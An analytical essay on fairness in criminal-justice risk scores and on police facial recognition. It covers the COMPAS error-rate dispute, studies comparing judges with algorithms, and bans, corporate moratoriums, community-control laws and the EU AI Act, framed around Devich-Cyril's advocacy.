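People disagree about which error rates to equalise in court risk scores. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, saw when they made pretrial decisions. In ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

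Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool's warnings were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, the police rearrested 63 per cent of the Black defendants with a medium or high score and 59 per cent of the white ones. Both sides' calculations were correct, but ProPublica measured how many of the people who were not rearrested had been flagged, while Northpointe measured how many of the flagged people were rearrested.

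To see why the two answers differ, consider two groups of 1,000 defendants, with rearrest rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of the people the police later rearrest, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correct warnings (60% of those rearrested) | 300 | 180 |
| All warnings (60% of them correct) | 500 | 300 |
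| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Share of those not rearrested whom the score flags | 40% | 17% |

The score is equally good at catching people and equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get a warning. If *p* is the group's rearrest rate, *c* the share of rearrested people the score catches and *r* the share of its warnings that are right, then the false positive rate is

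*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* × *c*.

A risk score's warnings may be correct equally often for two groups, and the score may flag the same share of true cases in each. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group, the false positive rates must then differ, unless the score never gives a false warning. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for a wider class of scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

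Debiasing can therefore shift unfairness but can't remove all of it. Suppose the court wants the score to flag 40 per cent of harmless people in both groups. It could wrongly flag another 160 people in the second group, but then only 39 per cent of the warnings there would be right, and nobody in the first group would be better off. The court could instead raise the score needed to flag people in the first group, which would spare some harmless people but miss more people the police later rearrest. This would also mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which is legally risky in the United States.

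### What a rearrest measures

The proof takes the rearrest rates as given. Devich-Cyril's remark about data from discriminatory processes applies most strongly here, because a rearrest depends on policing as well as on an offence. Suppose that 600 people in each group commit a new offence, but the police watch the first group more closely and catch 500 of its offenders and 300 of the second group's. This difference in policing alone would produce the rates of 50 and 30 per cent in the example.

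Each group then has 400 people who committed no offence. If the score cannot distinguish them from offenders who were never arrested, it flags 160 of them (40 per cent) in the first group and 69 (17 per cent) in the second, even though the two groups behave identically. The warnings would still appear equally reliable in a standard audit, because the audit uses the same arrest records. Training the score on more records of the same kind would not help.

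It is hard to know how often this happens, because the offences that police miss are also missing from the data. As with crime forecasts, it is probably a serious problem for drug possession and a smaller one for murder. Missed court dates are better evidence, because the court records them itself, regardless of where police patrol. But they still partly reflect who has a car, childcare and an employer who allows time off.

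### Are judges any better?

The best reply to Devich-Cyril is that without a score, a judge still has to guess who will come back to court, and judges have biases of their own. The most impressive evidence for this is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on past cases to predict who would miss court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, and tested it on cases it had not seen.

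The main difficulty was that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. A judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the file. The researchers therefore compared strict and lenient judges who had received similar mixes of cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the program to select which of them to jail, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. The program's selections prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' had.

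In the full simulation, the program cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Without any constraint on race, the program barely changed the share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic. When the researchers required it to release the same proportion of every racial group, it still cut missed court dates by about 23 per cent.

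These results show that a score need not widen racial gaps and could keep many people out of jail. Anyone who opposes all such scores should explain why that benefit isn't worth having. But the 41.9 per cent figure assumes that the court would follow the program and use its accuracy to release people. A court could equally use the program to jail as many people as before, but different ones.

Judges do not always follow risk assessments. Kentucky made the assessments compulsory in 2011, but Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their previous habits. Racial gaps in detention did not change once Stevenson accounted for regional differences. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined the first bail decision, an earlier stage of the same cases. Judges were more likely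 to overrule a recommendation against cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. This bias entered after the score was calculated, so a fairer score would not have removed it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 per cent did better, on fairness as well as accuracy, so it does not follow that judges should stop overruling scores.

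The most direct test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the score in some cases and not in others. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The trial covered one county and a simple points-based tool, much cruder than the New York program, so it does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues. But courts mostly use simple tools, and the large gains in New York were only simulated. On present evidence, giving judges a score usually seems to have little effect. This is a problem both for reformers who expect scores to greatly reduce jail populations and for critics who write as if algorithms decided sentences.

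### Allies and critics in AI ethics

Devich-Cyril counts Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, as an ally, and quotes her warning to Congress that these tools are "too powerful". Buolamwini is best known for measuring bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Grother and colleagues object to the common use of these results as evidence about facial recognition, because guessing gender and matching identities are different tasks with different software.

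Buolamwini and Devich-Cyril use such findings differently. In the testimony that Devich-Cyril quotes, Buolamwini objects to agencies adopting the tools before working out how to prevent abuse. Her objection would, at least in principle, allow a tool that has passed its tests and has proper safeguards. Devich-Cyril would oppose police use of even such a tool, and treats the error rates as one more reason to reject the technology.

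This puts them closer to writers who think "bias" is too narrow a frame. Nabil Hassein, a Black technologist, argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people gain nothing from helping the state to recognise them more reliably. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), worried that trying to repair systems distracts people from asking whether anyone should build them. Many fairness researchers now accept part of this. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wants better software but considers rules about how police use facial recognition no less important.

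The law professor Sandra Mayson offers the hardest challenge to Devich-Cyril's side in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). Mayson agrees that a score carries past inequality into the future, but argues that any prediction does, including a judge's own. If courts throw out the algorithm, judges will still make predictions, and those are harder to inspect. Mayson would rather change how courts respond to a high score, for instance by offering a lift to court or other support before considering jail. This argument seems right for pretrial decisions, because the judge has to decide something. It has less force when applied to facial recognition, since a city can decline to search its residents' faces.

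## Bans, company refusals and community control in practice

Devich-Cyril's proposed remedies became more radical between 2015 and 2020. Devich-Cyril first asked for public control of the technology, then urged companies to stop supplying the police, and finally called for a ban and for cutting off funding.

In Mic's *'Minority Report' Is Real*, a 2015 article on crime-prediction software, Devich-Cyril wanted to see the hotspot maps of Oakland, their home city, and complained that the suggested response to a hotspot was always more police. They thought other people could use such maps to guide social services and job training. The article gives an example from Memphis, where the criminologist Richard Janikowski traced hotspots in unexpected neighbourhoods to the demolition of public housing, which had displaced poor families. A city could respond to that finding by helping the families.

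The proposal is in tension with Devich-Cyril's complaint in the same interview that biased data reproduce inequality, because job training would also go to the wrong places. But misplaced job training would do far less harm, since it would not send anyone to jail.

In the October keynote, Cyril said that technology can serve democracy only "to the degree that it is democratized". They wanted their new civil rights act to replace piecemeal bills, but did not say what it should contain. The best guide to its contents is probably the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data, which the Center for Media Justice had signed in 2014 with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and others. These groups wanted an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, and protection from inaccurate data, but a police department could meet most of those demands and still keep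 its software.

### Asking companies to refuse

By 2018 Devich-Cyril was asking companies not to cooperate with police surveillance at all. Devich-Cyril's model was the campaign against Geofeedia, a company whose product let police monitor social media posts, including those of activists of colour. In 2016 the ACLU of Northern California reported that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were supplying Geofeedia with users' data. The Center for Media Justice, the ACLU and the campaign group Color of Change pressed the platforms to stop, and all three did.

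Cyril argues in *Watching the Black Body* that this can work again, because surveillance depends on data and the companies that hold it care what their users and staff think. That is true of Facebook but much less true of a company that sells only to the police. Cutting off one supplier may just send the police to another. In 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr, which also had access to Twitter's data, had alerted police to protests over the murder of George Floyd.

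Amazon was harder to persuade. In May 2018 the Center for Media Justice and dozens of other groups asked it to stop selling its Rekognition software to police. Amazon replied that outlawing technologies because some people might abuse them would make life worse. Devich-Cyril thought Amazon was assuming that everyone starts out equally safe from abuse.

Two years later, during the protests over Floyd's murder, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a federal law, and IBM said it would leave the business. In an interview with the news site Protocol, excerpted by MediaJustice, Devich-Cyril credited the language of "defund the police" for these moratoriums. In *Defund Facial Recognition*, they suspect the companies acted out of concern for profits and public relations. Both explanations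 could be right, since the protests made the sales more embarrassing.

Devich-Cyril had good reasons to distrust the pledges. Microsoft had no facial recognition contracts with local police to give up. It had also helped build the New York police's Domain Awareness System, which it pitched as an alternative to high police salaries. Amazon and Microsoft had not promised to stop selling to federal agencies, and both were lobbying over the laws that would let them resume sales.

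*Defund Facial Recognition* claims that a Washington State law that a Microsoft employee wrote does "almost nothing" to limit government use of the technology. This is too harsh, because the law generally requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance, though it leaves police free to search for a suspect's face in a database.

The companies have mostly kept to the wording of their pledges. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021, but in January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition. The department did not make clear whether the project involved matching faces. Microsoft kept its ban, and in 2024 also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM had promised only to stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a contract worth about $70 million for a British government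 system that would match faces for police and immigration officials.

Clearview AI and other specialist suppliers made no such pledge and kept selling to police, so the pledges affected who sold the technology more than whether police could buy it.

### Bans and budgets

A government moratorium applies to the buyer, so it works no matter which company is selling. This is probably why Devich-Cyril accepts government moratoriums as a step "on the road to its abolition" but dismisses companies' own moratoriums as short-term. Devich-Cyril would still prefer a complete ban.

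The bill they had in mind was stricter than the word "moratorium" suggests. According to Fight for the Future's *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), it would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed another law to allow it. State and local police would have had to adopt a similar ban to receive federal Byrne grants, which help fund policing. Congress did not pass the bill then or when its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023.

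Devich-Cyril also wanted to cut the funding. They supported protesters in Detroit who drove in a caravan past council members' homes to oppose a $219,000 extension of the police's facial recognition contract. Devich-Cyril also targeted about $1.8 billion in federal Homeland Security preparedness grants, some of which required local governments to spend at least a quarter on law enforcement. Their other targets included the budgets of the border and transport security agencies, the Pentagon's gifts of surplus equipment to police, and the foundations through which companies such as Amazon and Google donate to police departments.

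The lesser-known federal 1122 Program seems a better target for a campaign against facial recognition than surplus military equipment, because police can use the program to buy new equipment at a discount. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, a research group, reported in 2025 that the purchases it could trace included $9.6 million of surveillance technology, some of it facial recognition software.

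The budget campaign failed to remove facial recognition from Detroit, where the council approved the contract in September 2020. Less than three years later, the city's police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff after a search using the technology. In 2024, the police settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had also wrongly arrested, and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

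Common Dreams (2020) published a warning that cutting police budgets could backfire, because departments with less money for officers might turn to cheaper surveillance technology. Microsoft's pitch to New York suggests that the industry also saw this possibility. Devich-Cyril's combination of budget cuts and bans is therefore more coherent than either would be alone.

### What happened to the bans

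The 2020 essay puts the number of cities that had banned facial recognition at "at least nine", but it lists ten: San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and seven in Massachusetts, including Boston. By the end of 2025, none of them appears to have repealed its ban outright. San Francisco's voters loosened other controls in 2024 by allowing police to use new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

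Bans elsewhere have been less durable. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crime investigations in 2022. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's permission, which the legislature gave a year later. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

Police have also found ways around the rules. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run five searches for them since the 2019 ban, and that Austin officers had received results from at least 13 such searches. In New Orleans, a private group named Project NOLA ran live facial recognition on its own cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones, although the city's rules did not allow police to use the technology that way. The police chief paused the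 alerts in 2025.

These evasions are serious, but five known searches in five years is very few for a city as large as San Francisco. By February 2020, police agencies in and around Minneapolis had run hundreds of searches with Clearview alone. San Francisco's ban probably prevented many more searches than its officers outsourced, unless most of the outsourced searches are still secret.

The drawbacks of the bans are harder to establish. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of violent felonies and homicide, and with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for those crimes. This is the best evidence against a ban. But cities did not adopt the technology at random, and those that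 bought it may also have improved their policing in other ways. A 2022 study by Johnson and colleagues had linked facial recognition to larger racial gaps in arrests overall.

The experience of New Orleans suggests that a city may lose little by adopting a ban. Politico reported in 2023 that about ten months of searches under the looser rules had led to one arrest, and that nearly all the searches concerned Black suspects. But a small number of searches in one city can't settle the question, and even one arrest for murder could matter a great deal.

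A local ban also doesn't restrict federal agents. Minneapolis banned its own police from using facial recognition in February 2021. Hendrix (2026), in *AI, Surveillance and the Siege of Minneapolis*, describes how federal immigration agents used it in Minnesota five years later during Operation Metro Surge, an enforcement campaign that also intimidated protesters and observers. The failed moratorium bill would have covered those agents.

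New York City has been considering bans on facial recognition that would not cover the police. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before City Council Considers Bans* (2026) describes two bills that went to a council hearing on 2 March. One would bar facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, and the other would bar landlords from using it. Campaigners at the rally also wanted a ban on police use, which is the use that matters most from Devich-Cyril's point of view.

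Local opposition has also spread to cameras that read licence plates. Deceleration's *The Fight Against AI Surveillance and for Democracy* reports that more than 80 communities have cancelled, rejected or switched off such cameras.

### Who controls community control

Many cities have chosen oversight instead of a ban. In 2016 the ACLU and 16 other organisations launched a campaign for local laws known as Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, sets out how the model law works:

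1. The police publish a report on what a technology does and how it may affect civil rights, along with a binding policy for its use.
2. Residents comment, and an advisory committee that includes members of heavily watched communities assesses the likely harm.
3. The elected council votes. It may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the use will not have a disparate impact on any group.
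4. The police report every year on how they used it, and the council can change the policy or end the use.

Under the model law, the council can refuse almost any device or software that collects or analyses information about identifiable people, including tools the police already have. If it does not approve an existing tool within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, the police must stop using it. Residents can sue over violations, but they don't vote on the technology themselves, and the law doesn't define "community" or "control".

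The ACLU counts 24 jurisdictions with community control laws, covering more than 18 million people. Nearly half of those people live in New York City, where the POST Act requires the police to publish policies and consider public comments but gives the council no vote on individual technologies. Calling this disclosure law community control is misleading.

Seattle's 2017 ordinance shows how little an advisory group can do. The city's police were scanning about 37,000 licence plates a day and keeping the data for 90 days. The group asked the council to halve that period, but the council left it unchanged. By September 2021 the council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. Unpaid volunteers had to check the 353-page policy for police licence plate readers. On average, nine members of the public commented on each technology.

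The disclosure requirement was still useful because it revealed that Seattle's transport department was tracking people's movements through the wireless signals from their devices. After a public records request exposed a detective's unauthorised use of Clearview, campaigners won a ban from King County, which includes Seattle. Southerland treats this as a success for the ordinance, but the ban covered the county's own agencies, not Seattle's police.

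Oakland is a better example for supporters of oversight. In 2015, Mic listed it among cities budgeting as much as $160,000 for PredPol. Oakland's privacy commission found a predictive policing function inside a crime analysis tool, and in January 2021 the council banned both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The commission also opposed a $75,000 grant for private cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with police, and the money went to street lighting instead.

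Yet Oakland's police failed to audit their licence plate readers or report on them to the council as the law required. The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, eventually sued the city. San Diego's council cut many of the transparency provisions from its ordinance, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

The Center for Media Justice supported campaigns for these laws, with reservations. ACLU of the Nation's Capital's *DC Joins Nationwide Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort* (2016) lists 17 founding partners, and the Center is not among them, but it republished the ACLU's *Let There Be Light*, an article that promotes the campaign and praises Devich-Cyril. Devich-Cyril gave their view in Democracy Now!'s *Malkia Cyril on Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2018). They said some policy was better than none, but a use policy could give a brutal police department "a license" to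 obtain the technology. They wanted people to fight both for local laws and for "complete abolition". By 2020 they had given up on oversight of facial recognition.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles community group whose criticism Devich-Cyril mentioned in that interview, rejects the compromise. In *An Appeal to Advocates* (2016), the coalition demanded a total ban on new surveillance technology and reparations for people whose rights the police had violated. It argues that an oversight law turns a contested police practice into an approved one. Police can answer later objections by pointing to the hearing, and the people with time to attend are rarely the ones the police watch most. The coalition's *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) calls the result "surveillance bureaucracy".

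The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition can cite results in Los Angeles, where the police ended Laser in April 2019 and PredPol a year later without an oversight ordinance. But the coalition's *Automating Banishment* (2022) also counts the country's first public hearings on data-driven policing among the campaign's achievements, and the police department's inspector general had published a critical audit shortly before Laser ended. Hearings and audits are forms of oversight, so the coalition's victory partly undermines its case. The police also said they dropped PredPol because of budget pressure from the pandemic, and they launched a new data-driven programme in the same month.

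Southerland shares the coalition's goal but not its conclusion. He thinks an oversight law can work as a "ratchet" towards abolition, because campaigners can use disclosures to find a harmful tool, organise against it and win a ban. In the published version of his article, *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (Southerland, 2023), he still concedes that the laws have significant shortcomings. Progress towards abolition can also be reversed, as happened in San Diego.

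Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor who studies pretrial algorithms, argues in *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?* (2022) for shifting power over the algorithms to the communities that pretrial jailing harms most. Jessica Eaglin explains in a review for Jotwell that this would mean creating commissions to decide whether a court adopts a risk score and how it uses one. The members would include Black people with direct experience of jail or crime, and the rules would prevent technical experts from dominating the commissions.

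Okidegbe's proposal comes closest to the democratised technology that Devich-Cyril asked for in 2015. But some Black residents want more policing, and a commission that had real power and represented them fairly could approve a tool that Devich-Cyril thinks nobody should use. Neither Okidegbe nor Devich-Cyril can remove this risk, because community control is compatible with abolition only as long as the community wants abolition.

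### Audits, exceptions and risk tiers

Most governments have not given residents this sort of power. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, Ferguson (2022) divides the usual responses to police technology into trusting the police, banning the tools, and regulating them through policies and audits. Ferguson finds all three inadequate and proposes that lawmakers start by assuming that officials will abuse surveillance powers. Devich-Cyril makes much the same assumption, whereas most AI regulation is based on the assumption that officials will follow the rules if they are clear enough.

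The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few uses, allows "high-risk" ones under conditions such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and leaves most others lightly regulated. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and several match Devich-Cyril's demands:

| Practice | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Building a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web, as Clearview did | Prohibited |
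| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Prohibited |
| Forecasting crime by place, as PredPol did | Generally outside the prohibition |
| Inferring emotions from a face | Prohibited at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Police searches of recorded images for a face | Allowed as high-risk, usually with authorisation |

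The exceptions allow police to use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent serious threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in a list of serious crimes. A country must first pass a law that permits such use. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

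These rules would stop police from scanning a whole crowd of protesters just to learn who was there, but not necessarily from searching recorded footage afterwards for someone they suspected of an offence. To Devich-Cyril, the exceptions would leave the equipment in place and let the police decide when to ask for permission. A defender of the Act could reply that finding a kidnapped child is worth that risk. The Act also excludes national security, which the FBI used to justify much of its surveillance of Black activists.

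The Act's protections for high-risk systems are less secure than its prohibitions. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The protections matter for Devich-Cyril's complaint about automated public decisions because the Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk.

The United States has no comparable federal law on police facial recognition. Some states set conditions. Since 2024, for example, Maryland has limited police searches to certain crimes and barred officers from relying on a match alone to establish probable cause. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it. Agencies can grant themselves waivers, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

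Immigration agents use an app named Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. In January 2026 WIRED reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had been using the app for months without finishing the required impact assessment. An assessment gives the people photographed very little protection if the agency can complete it after deployment.

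Mainstream civil rights groups still hope to strengthen the rules. In *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology describes a "middle ground" in which guardrails make technology work for everyone. The centre supports the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent audits of algorithms used in important decisions, and also wants to ban domestic mass surveillance. The bill is closer to what Devich-Cyril asked for in 2015 than to what they asked for in 2020. It could help people whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a job or a home, but police departments could keep using software that passed the audit.
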